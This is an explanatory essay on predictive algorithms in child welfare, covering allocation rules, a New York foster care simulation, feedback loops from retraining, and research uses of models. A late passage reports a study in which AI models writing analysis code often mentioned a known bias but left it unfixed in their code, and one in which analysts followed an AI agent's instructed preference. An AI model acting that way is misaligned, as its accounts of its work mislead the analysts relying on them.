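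The researchers recommend that agencies report the ratio at several levels of supply to show how a budget cut would change it. They also suggest holding a lottery among everyone who scores above a lower threshold. In the example, the agency has places for 3.4 percent of people and could allocate them by lottery among the 20 percent who score above 1. Members of Group A would then have a 4.1 percent chance of a place and members of Group B a 2.7 percent chance, so the ratio would stay at 1.5 instead of rising to 2.0. However, some people with very high scores would lose their places to people with lower ones. That would be a real loss if the scores are accurate, but a small one if the differences near the top are mostly noise.

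### Ranking compared with reserved shares

In a related paper, *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) set accuracy aside and compare two common rules for allocating places. Under hierarchical prioritization, the agency serves everyone in the highest category, then the next, until it runs out of places. If it runs out partway through a category, everyone in that category has an equal chance of getting a place. Under weighted prioritization, each category receives a fixed share of the available places.

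Suppose 50 inner and 50 outer families apply for help. The high-need category contains 14 inner and 6 outer families, the medium category 16 and 14, and the low category 20 and 30. The weighted rule reserves 50 percent of places for the high-need category, 30 percent for the medium and 20 percent for the low. The agency treats inner and outer families in the same category alike.

| Rule | Places | Inner families helped | Outer families helped | Gap in points | Ratio |
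|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 35 | 44.0% | 26.0% | 18.0 | 1.7 |
| Hierarchical | 10 | 14.0% | 6.0% | 8.0 | 2.3 |
| Weighted | 35 | 41.3% | 28.7% | 12.6 | 1.4 |
| Weighted | 10 | 11.8% | 8.2% | 3.6 | 1.4 |

When the budget falls from 35 places to 10, the ratio rises under the hierarchical rule, which now serves only the high-need category, where inner families are most overrepresented. The ratio stays the same under the weighted rule because every category loses the same proportion of its places. Moon and Guha show that the ratio under the hierarchical rule can become arbitrarily large as resources shrink. How far it rises in practice depends on who is in the top category. If that category contained no outer families, a severe enough cut would leave them with no places.

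The rules also differ in how one group's growth affects another. Under the hierarchical rule with 35 places, the 30 medium-need families each have a 50 percent chance of getting one. If three more families join the high-need category, that chance falls to 40 percent. A sudden increase in reports from one part of a city could therefore make families elsewhere less likely to get help even though their own circumstances have not changed, which would not happen with fixed weights.

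An audit of a model's errors would miss this disparity, because the example contains no prediction errors and no discrimination within categories. But the disparity does not make the weighted rule better. With ten places, the hierarchical rule helps ten high-need families, while the weighted rule helps five and gives the other five places to families with less need. That is hard to defend to the high-need families who go without. The weights are a political choice too, and the paper's simple models cannot determine what they should be.

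### Scoring places instead of families

An agency can also decide which areas should have more services instead of ranking families. *Aligning a Household-Level Service Array Through a Jurisdiction-Wide Child Maltreatment Prevention Effort* (Green, Glass and colleagues, December 2025) describes a protocol for doing this. It contains no results, and in September 2025 the team was still recruiting a jurisdiction to try it.

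The method, risk terrain modelling, comes from criminology, where researchers use it to find places where crime is likely. The team would divide a jurisdiction into a grid of squares smaller than standard census areas. For each square, it would assemble:

- substantiated cases of maltreatment, which are the target;
- violent crime, including assaults, homicides and domestic disturbance calls;
- an index of deprivation from census data on poverty, crowding, unemployment and similar conditions;
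- features of the area such as bars, liquor stores, dangerous buildings, daycares and places of worship.

Boosted trees would use these data, along with figures from neighbouring squares, to produce a smoothed risk map. The highest-risk squares, perhaps the top quarter, would receive extra services for about three years. The options include nurse visits for new parents, early childhood education, mobile clinics and a basic income. Participation would be voluntary and open to every qualifying household in a chosen square.

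Offering services by area avoids some of the harm of a personal score. A mother can accept a nurse's visit because the service is available on her street, without anyone having predicted that she will mistreat her child. Families with no agency record can also get help if they live in a chosen square. However, some households will receive help they do not need, while families in difficulty a few streets outside the boundary will not qualify. An area can also carry a stigma, and labelling a square with only a few homes comes close to labelling the people in it.

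The map can still reproduce unequal scrutiny. Green and colleagues write that they aim at this stage to smooth the historical pattern of maltreatment, not "to identify regions of latent risk". That pattern includes only cases that someone reported and an agency confirmed, so a square where people report more readily will look more dangerous, like the first of the two invented New York districts. Arrest data may have the same effect, because police also patrol some areas more than others. When a square has high figures for both maltreatment and crime, the two sources may seem to confirm each other, although both partly measure official attention.

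The researchers reply that the services are optional and supportive, so a biased map does less damage than one used to direct investigators. That is fair, but a wrong map would still send help away from places where abuse goes unreported. Placing more nurses and teachers in a square could also bring more reports, a concern critics raised about Hello Baby. The next version of the map might then select the same square again even if its children had become safer.

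To limit such effects, the team proposes grouping squares by characteristics such as race and poverty, then choosing the highest-scoring squares within each group. A jurisdiction could, for example, choose the same number of squares from every group. This form of weighted prioritization would prevent any one kind of neighbourhood from receiving all the services or none. It would not correct errors in how squares are ranked within a group, and if the groups differed in size, squares in larger groups would have a lower chance of being chosen.

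After several years of services, the team would return to household predictions, training a second model to estimate each household's chance of maltreatment under different combinations of services. The model would leave out child welfare records but could use consumer data, hospital admissions, arrests and school records. It could also score households that had never had contact with the agency. A household that received services and did not appear in the child welfare system would count as having no maltreatment, so the services would appear to have worked even where abuse went unreported. The researchers suggest that caseworkers might receive a report on each family that avoids the words "high risk", though the family would still have a score.

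## A simulation of New York State foster care with a screening algorithm

*A Data-Driven Simulation of the New York State Foster Care System* (Du, Ionescu and colleagues, 2022) simulates a whole system for a year, with and without an algorithm that decides which reports to investigate, whereas Moon and colleagues simulated a single round of allocation. On its project page, University at Buffalo's *Services for Foster Youth*, the researchers' group asks, "can we predict the long-term effects of our predictions?" Three of the four researchers had also worked on the Chafee study by Yan and colleagues.

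A field experiment could hardly answer this, because agencies do not let an algorithm screen reports alone. Grimon and Mills write that including a group screened only by the algorithm in their Colorado trial would have been legally and practically infeasible.

Du and colleagues judged the algorithm against the goal of racial equity and a goal from the Family First Prevention Services Act of 2018, which gives states financial incentives to keep children out of foster care.

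### How simulated children enter, stay in and leave care

The simulation is a system dynamics model, which tracks how many people move each month between stages, in this case a report, an investigation, foster care and discharge. Du and colleagues fitted the foster care stage to AFCARS records of Black and white youth in New York from 2000 to 2017. They left out other groups because the data were too sparse for precise estimates.

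To model entries into foster care, the simulation uses the month-to-month change in admissions, measured separately for each age and race. These changes averaged close to zero, so the simulation continues from the real figures with small random changes.

Lengths of stay fell into two clusters, short and long, at every age. Between 10 and 30 percent of entrants had short stays. Among ten-year-olds, the median short stay was 10 days for white children and 9 for Black children, while the median long stay was 680 days for white children and 804 for Black children. Long stays were longer for Black youth across age groups. The researchers link this to poverty, since parents often need housing before a child can return, and to poorer access to services such as mental health treatment.

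The number of young people in care in any month is then a sum over all earlier months:

number in care = Σ (entries in a past month × share still in care since then)

If 100 young people entered in January and 90 percent of them are still in care in March, they add 90 to the March total.

The simulation used only data from before fiscal year 2018 to predict monthly counts of Black and white youth for that year. For both groups, the predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the real counts. The correlation for the Black share of the total was 0.78. These correlations show that the simulated and real figures rose and fell together, but not that they were equal, since a forecast that was 10 percent too high every month would have a correlation of 1. One year is also a short test, because many stays in foster care last about two years.

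The test covers only what happens inside foster care. AFCARS has no records of children who were reported but not removed from their homes, so Du and colleagues had to assume how screening and investigation work.

### An algorithm takes over the screening

The simulation assumes that every reported child would have either a long or a short stay if placed. Screeners accept 70 percent of reports about long-stay children, and 70 percent of the long-stay children investigated then enter care. For short-stay children, both rates are 10 percent. Each long-stay entry therefore implies about two reports (1 / (0.7 × 0.7)), and each short-stay entry implies 100 (1 / (0.1 × 0.1)).

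Every simulated child has a profile of two random numbers, which stand in for the records a real model would use. The profiles of short-stay children centre on 0, and those of long-stay children on 1, 2 or 10. The further apart the centres, the more easily an algorithm can separate the groups. The researchers trained a logistic regression, based on Allegheny County's first tool, to distinguish children who had entered care from reported children who had not. The model then made every screening decision for a year, while people made the later decisions at the same rates as before.

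The number of young people in care rose in every version of the simulation, and most when the profiles were easiest to separate. The number of long stays also rose, as did the Black-white gap in them. Du and colleagues conclude that the algorithm reduced short stays and the Black-white gap in short stays, but this depends on how well the algorithm can separate the profiles.

They show the size of these effects only in charts. The table below applies their assumed rates to an invented month in which 100 young people, 60 Black and 40 white, enter care and 80 percent of each group have long stays. The algorithm's cut-off is halfway between the two profile centres, roughly where their training method would put it.

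| In one month | Screeners decide | Algorithm, hard to separate (centre 1) | Algorithm, default (centre 2) | Algorithm, easy to separate (centre 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-stay entries | 80 | 87 | 105 | 114 |
| Short-stay entries | 20 | 48 | 16 | 0 |
| Black minus white, long stays | 16 | 17 | 21 | 23 |
| Black minus white, short stays | 4 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Children investigated | 314 | 604 | 308 | 163 |

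### Why the numbers and the gaps move

The 80 long-stay entries imply 163 reports, of which screeners accepted 114. An algorithm that recognises every long-stay profile accepts all 163, and 70 percent of those children enter care, which raises long-stay entries from 80 to 114. It also rejects all 2,000 reports about short-stay children, so short stays disappear. The total in care still rises, because a child who stays 680 days is counted for about 22 months, compared with a third of a month for a child who stays ten days.

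Long-stay entries can rise by at most 43 percent because the simulation assumes that screeners miss 30 percent of long-stay children. If they missed 10 percent, the ceiling would be 11 percent. The direction of the result is plausible, but its size depends on the assumed miss rate, which nobody measured.

Placing more children in care is a failure by the standard of the 2018 law, but it may not be a failure for the children if those the algorithm adds are in serious danger. Du and colleagues recognise this and describe a conflict between reducing placements and better identifying the families whom the present system would separate. The simulation does not measure harm, so it cannot show which of the two matters more.

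The racial gap in long stays widens because the total number of long stays grows. The simulated profiles do not include race, so the algorithm multiplies Black and white entries by the same factor. In the example, Black long-stay entries rise from 48 to 69 and white ones from 32 to 46. The gap grows from 16 to 23, but the ratio stays at 1.5. More Black families lose a child, even though the algorithm treats Black and white children with the same profile identically. Likewise, the gap in short stays shrinks when there are fewer of them.

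Biased reporting has a different effect. In one version of the simulation, Du and colleagues assumed that screeners accept only 6 percent of reports about short-stay Black children, compared with 10 percent for white children. Because the number of children who enter care is known, a lower acceptance rate implies more reports: 2,000 instead of 1,200 for the 12 Black short-stay entries in the example. Screeners had been filtering out the extra reports, but the default algorithm accepts about 8 percent of short-stay reports regardless of race. As a result, about 16 Black children enter care for short stays, instead of about 9 without the reporting bias.

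### How the assumptions compare with real agencies

If 10 to 30 percent of entrants have short stays, the assumed rates imply that screeners accept 13 to 19 percent of all reports and that 25 to 44 percent of investigated children enter care. In Allegheny County, by contrast, staff accepted 48 percent of reports before the county adopted its tool, and 13 percent of investigated children entered care within two years, according to Chouldechova and colleagues. New York may differ from Pennsylvania, but screeners who accept about half of all reports probably miss fewer long-stay children than the simulation assumes.

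The assumption that rates after screening stay fixed is also doubtful. Reviewers of the paper pointed out that investigators might confirm a smaller share of cases if screeners accepted more. In the example, the algorithm adds 49 long-stay children to the investigators' caseload. If 35 percent of them entered care instead of 70 percent, the total entering care would be 97 rather than 114.

The simulation also puts no limit on the agency's capacity. When profiles are hard to separate, investigations in the example nearly double, from 314 to 604 a month, which few agencies could staff. Du and colleagues left the cut-off at its default because choosing one would have been a value judgement, but a real agency would set it to match its staff. Chapin Hall's *Understanding complexity in the foster care system* argues that limited resources also make entries and exits depend on each other. For instance,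 a shortage of foster homes could lead workers to remove fewer children or return children home sooner.

The simulation's most important assumption is that nobody overrides the algorithm. Du and colleagues stress that agencies use such tools as suggestions at most. Stapleton and colleagues found that the share of children investigated hardly changed when Allegheny County introduced the first version of its screening tool, going from 50.5 to 50.2 percent for Black children and from 42.7 to 43.1 percent for white children. In a later study, Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the racial gap narrowed, the opposite of what the simulation predicts.

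Another test comes from a large county in the western United States, where software could display scores in morning screening meetings but not in afternoon ones. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) uses this accidental difference to study about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023. Access to the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk reports and to send more of the accepted cases to a gentler assessment track. These effects faded over time and did not appear for higher-risk reports. Vaithianathan develops such tools, but a finding that their influence is small and temporary does little to promote them.

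Other evidence supports part of the simulation's mechanism. In data from 121 counties, Eiermann found that confirmed maltreatment rose among high-risk children after agencies adopted predictive tools, but fell slightly overall. These children were especially likely to come from families on public assistance. The randomized trial in Northampton County also found more foster placements among the children at highest predicted risk. Tools may therefore concentrate intervention on the families they score highest, as in the simulation, without increasing it overall.

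### How one record leads to another

Du and colleagues trained their algorithm once, so they did not simulate an agency that retrains a model on records its own scores helped create. In such an agency, an investigation can leave a record that raises the family's score at the next report, and the higher score makes another investigation more likely, much as past Chafee services raise a young person's predicted services. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on such effects, uses the term "self-fulfilling feedback loop" for cases where decisions based on a model confirm its predictions.

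Suppose Groups A and B each contain 10,000 families, and someone reports every family once a year. Children in the two groups are in equal danger, but Group A starts with 3,250 records and Group B with 2,750, perhaps because teachers in one district used to report more readily. The agency can investigate 8,000 families a year. It would split these investigations equally if the groups had the same number of records, but a group gets one extra investigation for every two records it has above the two groups' average. In both groups, 40 percent of investigations leave a new record, and records never expire.

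| Round | Records, A | Records, B | Investigated, A | Investigated, B | New records, A | New records, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,250 | 2,750 | 4,125 | 3,875 | 1,650 | 1,550 |
| 2 | 4,900 | 4,300 | 4,150 | 3,850 | 1,660 | 1,540 |
| 3 | 6,560 | 5,840 | 4,180 | 3,820 | 1,672 | 1,528 |

The gap in investigations grows from 250 to 300 and then 360, although the danger is the same throughout. If k is the share of records the model still counts a year later, q the share of investigations that leave a record, and s the number of extra investigations per extra record, then

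next gap in records = (k + q × s) × present gap

Here that factor is 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2, so the gap grows by a fifth each year. If half of all records expired every year, the factor would be 0.7, and the gap in investigations would fall from 250 to 175 and then to about 120. With permanent records, k is 1 and the gap widens however little weight the model gives them. This is a reason to worry about predictors such as whether a parent has ever been in jail, even when they add little to a single score.

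### What retraining does to the loop

After the first round, 16.5 percent of all Group A families have a new record, compared with 15.5 percent in Group B. A model retrained on every reported family would treat this gap as a real difference in risk and keep giving weight to old records. If it were retrained only on investigated families, the rate of new records would be 40 percent in both groups, and there would be no reason to give old records any weight.

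Allegheny County's developers trained their model only on investigated children, which gives some protection against entrenching inequalities. Du and colleagues' algorithm counted children whom nobody had investigated as not needing care, so retraining it would give less protection. The protection also fails if investigators treat a long file as evidence against a family and confirm new allegations more readily. Chouldechova and colleagues warned that a model that gives families higher scores for past investigations would worsen any bias in those investigations.

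Most of the mathematics of such loops comes from other fields. Ensign and Friedler (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that a model updated with the crimes police discover can keep sending police to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. Adding crimes that residents report weakens this effect but does not remove it. Child welfare investigations usually begin with a report from outside the agency, so the loop should be weaker than in police patrols if those reports are not biased.

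Feedback loops can also settle: earlier research showed that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if the model has only a small influence on its future data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proved that suitably constrained retraining can converge even when that influence is strong, as long as the data contain a stable signal. But a stable model can still be unfair. If neighbours and teachers consistently report one group more readily, that pattern may be as stable as any real difference in danger.

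Agencies cannot avoid the problem by never retraining their models. *A Conceptual Framework for Using Machine Learning to Support Child Welfare Decisions* (2022) points out that law, policy and practice change, so a model that isn't retrained is likely to become less accurate and less fair.

### Later simulations and the missing data

Researchers have also simulated child welfare systems to test other policies, which is the more common use. *Scaling Up Housing Services Within the Child Welfare System* (Fowler, Marcal and colleagues, 2020) used system dynamics to study a federal programme that gives rent subsidies to families at risk of losing a child to foster care. In Britain, *Temporal meta-optimiser based sensitivity analysis (TMSA) for agent-based models* (2024) applied this method to test the assumptions in models of local children's services.

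In a more recent Duke University dissertation, *Essays on the Economics of Child Welfare and Institutional Design*, Suh (2026) simulated assigning cases to investigators using estimates of each investigator's performance as well as investigators' preferences. This system could reduce unnecessary placements by up to 14 percent while also reducing missed maltreatment and total placements. The conflict that Du and colleagues found between accuracy and fewer placements therefore may not apply to every use of prediction.

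No published study appears to follow a child welfare model through several rounds of retraining. New York City's ACS has suitable records because it retrained its model partly on cases the model had already scored. ACS could score the same new families with the old and new versions and check whether the gap in scores between neighbourhoods had grown. Hospital records could then help to show whether a wider gap reflected a feedback loop or a real change in danger to children.

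Testing the New York State simulation would require linking hotline records, including those of children who never entered care, to foster care records. The linked records would show how many children screeners miss who later have long stays in care, and whether screeners accept reports at different rates by race. Counties that already use a score could compare long and short stays before and after they introduced it, and check how often staff overrode it. A rise in long stays and a fall in short ones would support the simulation, most clearly where staff seldom overrode the score. An agency could also investigate a small random sample of low-scoring reports, so that the data for its next model would include some cases the previous model had not selected.

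## Using models to study the system instead of deciding who gets help

Du and colleagues tested their screening algorithm on simulated children, so its mistakes harmed no family. The same group's Chafee study used the records of real young people, but nobody received more or less help because of its predictions. Yan and colleagues argue for using predictive models to study the system rather than to score families.

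Forensic social science, a term from a 2015 paper by McFarland and others, uses predictive models together with social theory to find and test explanations, without acting on individual predictions. It differs from point-of-decision use, in which a model's output determines or guides a decision about a particular child or family, as Allegheny County's score does at the child welfare hotline.

A forensic study starts with simple models containing only the factors that are important according to existing theory. The researcher then gives a complex model every available factor and compares the results. If the complex model predicts no better, the theory has probably missed little in those data. If it predicts better, the researcher finds out which factors made the difference and looks for an explanation. Factors that add nothing also help narrow the search. In the Chafee study, the recorded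 reasons for a child's removal barely changed the predictions, so researchers studying who gets services can examine other factors first.

### What changes when an agency acts on a prediction

The most accurate model in the Chafee study had a root mean squared error of 2.18 services. A researcher can tolerate errors of that size, because one explanation can reliably predict better than another even if both are often wrong. If an agency allocated services by the predictions, each error would give a young person too much or too little help.

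Averages are also much easier to estimate than individual outcomes. The data cover 49 states and the District of Columbia, or about 1,600 young people per jurisdiction. If the individual errors are independent, the uncertainty in the average for a jurisdiction of that size is roughly

2.18 / √1,600 ≈ 0.05 services

Averaged over many people, the data can show that one state records 0.25 more services per person than another, even though predictions for individuals often miss by much more than that. But averaging removes only random error, so two states that record the same help differently will still appear to differ. The racial differences in the model's errors are probably too small to affect conclusions about age and state, but they would be harder to ignore in a study of racial gaps.

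Even a perfectly accurate model of Chafee services would only reproduce last year's allocation. That is useful to researchers studying how agencies allocate services, but an agency needs to know who would benefit from them. Fewer than 5 percent of the young people in the study received help with education costs or support for college. A model trained on their records would predict similarly low rates of help, even if many more of them needed it.

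Some software lets young people tell the agency what they need. Yan and colleagues describe one such platform, Think of Us. Santa Clara County in California and the state of Nebraska piloted it. Young people enter their own goals, the software suggests steps towards them, and caseworkers receive a prompt when a need goes unmet. This gives the agency information about need that is missing from counts of past services.

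A factor that predicts well who receives services may also not be the cause. Among people of the same age, those who had spent longer in care received fewer services. Perhaps agencies concentrate on newcomers, or perhaps long-term foster parents teach skills that would otherwise come from a programme. The model would predict equally well in either case, but staff would need reminders about young people they have overlooked in the first and might not need to change anything in the second.

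This objection is weaker against tools that only rank people. An agency can offer help to families at high risk of removal without knowing what causes the risk. But it needs to know whether the help works for the families it selects, and a risk score doesn't measure that.

### From young people to states and policies

Because a young person's state predicted services far better than most personal characteristics, Yan and colleagues suggest that research could identify "which states or policies are most in need of service". A high-scoring state might have more money, different political priorities or better-distributed providers. Researchers could ask similar policy questions about age, such as whether there is a best time to offer each kind of help and whether agencies wait too long.

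Theory suggests which states to compare. If states copy their neighbours, adjacent states should resemble each other even when their politics differ, whereas if politicians copy allies elsewhere, distant states with similar politics should look alike. Yan and colleagues also mention migration between states and the influence of charitable foundations as possible explanations. A model that includes only the name of the state cannot distinguish between these explanations, but it can show researchers where to look for evidence.

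Yan and colleagues contrast this finding with the common assumption that young people's needs and demographics drive services. But the federal data do not measure need directly, so the state where a young person lives could look important partly because agencies record it much better than they record need.

Better data might fix that, but collecting more detailed records about young people would mean closer surveillance of them and their families. Yan and colleagues call this a potential trade-off, because nobody can know beforehand whether extra data will improve the predictions. They suggest collecting more information about the system instead. Public data on service providers could show which services each offers, what criteria caseworkers use and what limits their choices. Such data would help explain the differences between states without collecting more information about families.

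### The Fragile Families Challenge

Yan and colleagues' main example of forensic social science is the prediction competition that Matthew Salganik and others organised, called the Fragile Families Challenge. It used a survey of families in 20 large US cities whose children were born around the year 2000. The organisers gave researchers 12,942 variables collected between a child's birth and age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes:

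- the child's school grades;
- the child's grit, or perseverance;
- whether the household had experienced eviction;
- its level of material hardship;
- whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job;
- whether the caregiver had taken part in job training.

The survey measured these outcomes when the children were 15, although Yan and colleagues give the age as 18. The organisers gave teams the outcomes for about half of the families and scored their predictions on families whose outcomes had been withheld. They received 457 applications, and 160 teams submitted valid predictions.

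The benchmark was a regression on four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her education, her marital status, and the same outcome or a close substitute measured at age nine. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best models beat this benchmark only slightly. The size of a model's error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method, so different methods tended to fail on the same families. Switching to another algorithm would not have improved the predictions for those families much.

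The 160 teams had thousands of variables to work with, and their best predictions of grades had an R² of 0.19, where 1 would be perfect. The typical error was therefore √(1 − 0.19) = 0.9 times the error from predicting the average, a reduction of 10 percent.

R² is harder to interpret for yes-or-no outcomes. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, which reanalysed the competition, reports that 6 percent of families in the training data had experienced eviction, while 23 percent of caregivers had taken part in job training. Such differences in how common the outcomes are make it hard to tell which one the teams predicted best, though they do not strengthen the case for the complex models.

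### Why life outcomes are hard to predict

When the results came out, Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told Princeton's school of public affairs that there were two possible explanations: either luck plays a major role in people's lives, or social scientists' theories omit important variables (Princeton SPIA, 2020).

For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much better or worse than the best model had predicted. The lead interviewer in each case did not know the predicted or actual grades, which reduced the temptation to steer the conversation towards an explanation.

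They divide the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variance in outcomes among people who look identical in the data. Learning error is the squared difference between the model's prediction and the true average for those people. For example, a group of children with identical records might have a true average grade of 3.0, with a standard deviation of 0.7. If a model predicts 2.8 for all of them, the learning error is 0.2² = 0.04 and the irreducible error is 0.7² = 0.49. A perfect algorithm would eliminate the learning error, but the irreducible error would remain.

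Adding cases reduces only the learning error. Adding factors can reduce the irreducible error, but it also gives the model more combinations to learn, so the learning error may grow.

The interviews gave examples of what the survey had missed. The model predicted an average grade of 3.15 for a boy whom the researchers call Charles, but he reported 1.75. He attended an online school and spent that term working in the basement, where he often played video games. His mother ended the arrangement and his grades recovered. A survey at age nine could not have recorded these later events.

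Lola's grades were better than predicted, at 3.75 instead of 3.04. When she was young and her mother was involved in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning. A survey could have asked about the neighbour, but an agency would know about this help only if it kept a very detailed file on Lola's home life. The interviews cannot prove that these events caused the grades, and they did not reveal a short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

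Richer personal data can improve predictions. *Large language models predict cognition and education*, a 2025 study of people born in Britain in 1958, used language models to predict participants' cognition and education from essays they had written. The predictions were close to or better than those based on genetic data or expert assessment. The researchers add that this accuracy does not show why the essays are so informative. Using such data also raises the question of whose essays, messages or diaries an agency should be allowed to read.

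Lundberg and colleagues expect prediction to be easier over very short time horizons, or when the past value of an outcome is a good guide to its future value. Some child welfare predictions have these features. For example, Denmark's forecasts of removal cover four months, and the Chafee model uses data on last year's services. The competition's results therefore don't imply that every child welfare model is as weak as its entries. But when a prediction is based mostly on last year's decision, an agency learns little from it that it could not find in the file. Lundberg and colleagues advise decision makers to focus less on accuracy and more on whether using the predictions improves outcomes.

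In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) tried to predict whether children would return to their parents after receiving services from an agency in the US Midwest. Their best model based on a standard risk questionnaire predicted the outcome correctly for 86.4 percent of families, but it identified only 16.7 percent of the cases in which the child did not go home. A model based on topics in caseworkers' notes identified 35.7 percent of those cases. They recommend using the notes to study how the system works rather than to predict outcomes.

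The test was very small, though. The questionnaire results are consistent with a test set of 44 families, six of whom did not reunite, and a model that identified one of those six. If that is right, predicting that all 44 families would reunite would have been equally accurate. This is good evidence against relying on that model, but it cannot show that models built on larger datasets would do no better.

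### Agencies still have to choose

An agency that stops scoring families still has more reports and requests for help than it can handle. Erin Dalton, Allegheny County's human services director, told the Associated Press that workers should not have to make 14,000 to 16,000 screening decisions a year "with incredibly imperfect information". The county's model developers have said that using such tools is a moral imperative, because wrongly screening out a report can end in a child's death.

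In *A Conceptual Framework for Using Machine Learning to Support Child Welfare Decisions*, Brian Chor, Kit Rodolfa and Rayid Ghani want models to support workers' judgement but not replace it, because hotline workers have little time to combine scattered records. In their main example, an agency checks every month which foster placements are likely to break down, so that caseworkers can refer those children first for help that might keep the placement going.

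They want the agency to choose which decision the model will inform, whom it will affect and what help will be available before anyone builds it, then to test the model in the field and monitor it. They also insist on transparency. Illinois hired a firm to identify children at risk of death or serious injury within two years, but the firm kept its method secret. The state stopped using the model, which had flagged too many children as high-risk while missing some who later suffered severe harm.

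Human decisions can be biased too, as the unwarranted disparity in Michigan shows. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the developers of Allegheny County's tool, believes algorithms can "help guard against subjectivity and bias". In most studies of scores in use, racial gaps narrowed or stayed about the same. In 2022 Allegheny County gave the Associated Press an unpublished analysis in which the tool's developers had found no statistically significant effect on the racial gap in investigations. The 2026 study by Rittenhouse and colleagues later found that the gap had narrowed.

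Yan and colleagues compare their model's predictions with past allocations, not with what caseworkers would do if they saw the predictions, so they do not test this reply.

Still, an agency can choose who gets help without scoring individuals. It could offer every 17-year-old an appointment about housing, open applications to all, or hold a lottery when there are too few places. Each option has drawbacks. For example, a lottery ignores urgent need, and applications favour people who already know about the service. But young people can understand and challenge such rules, and research on the system can show where they fail. The developers' argument is stronger at the hotline, where someone must quickly decide about a child who may be in danger and a lottery would be indefensible.

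### Correcting disparities inside the model

Another reply is that developers can correct disparities inside the model. Rodolfa and others argue that this need not reduce accuracy much. One common correction uses a different cut-off for each group. For example, a hypothetical county has 100 places on a support programme and two groups, each with 100 children in need. A single cut-off reaches 36 of those children in Group A and 25 in Group B. The county then raises the cut-off for Group A and lowers it for Group B until the programme reaches the same number of children in need in each group.

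| | Places, A | Places, B | Children in need reached, A | Children in need reached, B | Total reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cut-off | 60 | 40 | 36 | 25 | 61 |
| Separate cut-offs | 48 | 52 | 30 | 30 | 60 |

In this example, the fairer allocation moves twelve places to Group B, and the programme reaches only one fewer child in need. The loss is small because children just above and just below a cut-off have similar chances of needing help.

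The correction depends on accurate records of need. If the county has overlooked another 50 children in need in Group B, the group really has 150, and the correction still gives it too few places. If the scores decide investigations instead of places on a programme, lowering the cut-off for Group B to equalise detection rates sends investigators to more of its families, which those families may not want.

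Oregon tried a fairness correction in the statewide screening tool that it introduced in 2018 and dropped in 2022. The state had based the tool on Allegheny County's and explored at least four other algorithms, according to the Associated Press. One of them, a pilot to help decide when foster children could go home, was on hold by April 2022. Correcting a model's scores this way doesn't change the records behind them or the reporting and investigation practices that produced those records. To examine those records and practices, an agency needs the kind of study that Yan and colleagues propose.

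### When research models mislead

Research models can also do harm if nobody asks how the data were produced. Suppose a hotline receives reports about 100 children with identical records. Staff screen in 50, whose families receive an investigation and services, and 10 percent of these children are reported again. Staff screen out the other 50, and 30 percent of them are reported again. A model trained on all 100 estimates the risk of another report at 20 percent. But a screener needs to know the risk for children who get no help, which is 30 percent, provided the two groups really were alike.

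A researcher can make the same mistake and conclude that these children were never in much danger. One remedy is to train the model only on children whom staff screened out, but the researcher has to recognise the problem first.

AI models that write analysis code often fail to handle this problem. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to build predictors for child welfare, healthcare and employment. Without guidance, none of the six older models handled the problem correctly in the child welfare task. The five newer models did so in 23 percent of their responses. In another 57 percent, they mentioned the problem in their explanations but did not fix it in their code.

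When the instructions specified the target, the necessary assumption and the method, the models wrote suitable code 99 to 100 percent of the time. The newer models generally needed only a simple description of how decisions affect outcomes, but someone still has to know the child welfare system well enough to write it. Analysts may not catch the error later. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92 percent of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour.

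Yan and colleagues similarly warn that computational methods without theory tend to produce naive interpretations. They also cite a 2023 review by Hall and others, three of whom worked on the Chafee study. The review covered 15 studies, published between 2010 and early 2020, that used machine learning to predict child welfare outcomes and recommended how to act on the predictions.

| What the 15 studies did | Number |
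|---|---|
| Took ethics, equity or bias into account when designing or introducing the model | 6 |
| Evaluated the model's performance on any of these | 3 |
| Had a team from more than one broad discipline | 5 |
| Reported a concrete plan to use the model in practice | 2 |

Six of the studies didn't mention any of four common weaknesses in the data: subjective judgements, racial disparities, proxy targets and heavier surveillance of some communities. The review is small and predates most of the audits of Allegheny County's tool, so it may not describe current research. But its last row shows how easily studying the system can turn into deciding who gets help. Thirteen studies had no plan to use their models, yet all of them recommended actions based on the predictions. An agency that finds an accurate model in a journal may adopt it even if the researchers didn't intend it to be used.

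### The case for removing the tools altogether

Other critics want agencies to stop using predictive models entirely, a position for which Yan and colleagues cite the writer and researcher J. Khadijah Abdurahman. These critics argue that models built on past records reinforce the surveillance of families of colour and families who use public benefits. Abdurahman also questions the value of better prediction, given the known harm of surveillance.

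That question applies even to a perfectly accurate and well-calibrated model. If investigations and removals harm many families, a better model may only help an agency do harm more efficiently. Corrections such as separate cut-offs do not answer this objection, because it concerns what the agency does to families after identifying them.

The abolitionist position also poses a problem for forensic social science. Researchers use the same files, which agencies often collected from parents who had little choice, and their findings can become a reason to keep collecting such data. Yan and colleagues' proposal to gather data about service providers instead of families addresses part of this concern.

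Abolishing a model leaves the hotline, the records and the power to remove children in place. In a 2021 memo, the US health department found racial disparities "at nearly every major decision-making point" of the child welfare system, and most of those decisions involve no algorithm. Some children are also in serious danger, and in Grimon and Mills's Colorado trial, children had fewer hospital visits for injuries when workers could see scores. The argument for abolishing the tools is therefore strongest when it is part of an argument for a much smaller system of investigation and removal. It is weaker against a model used to offer voluntary help, as long as accepting the help does not lead to monitoring.

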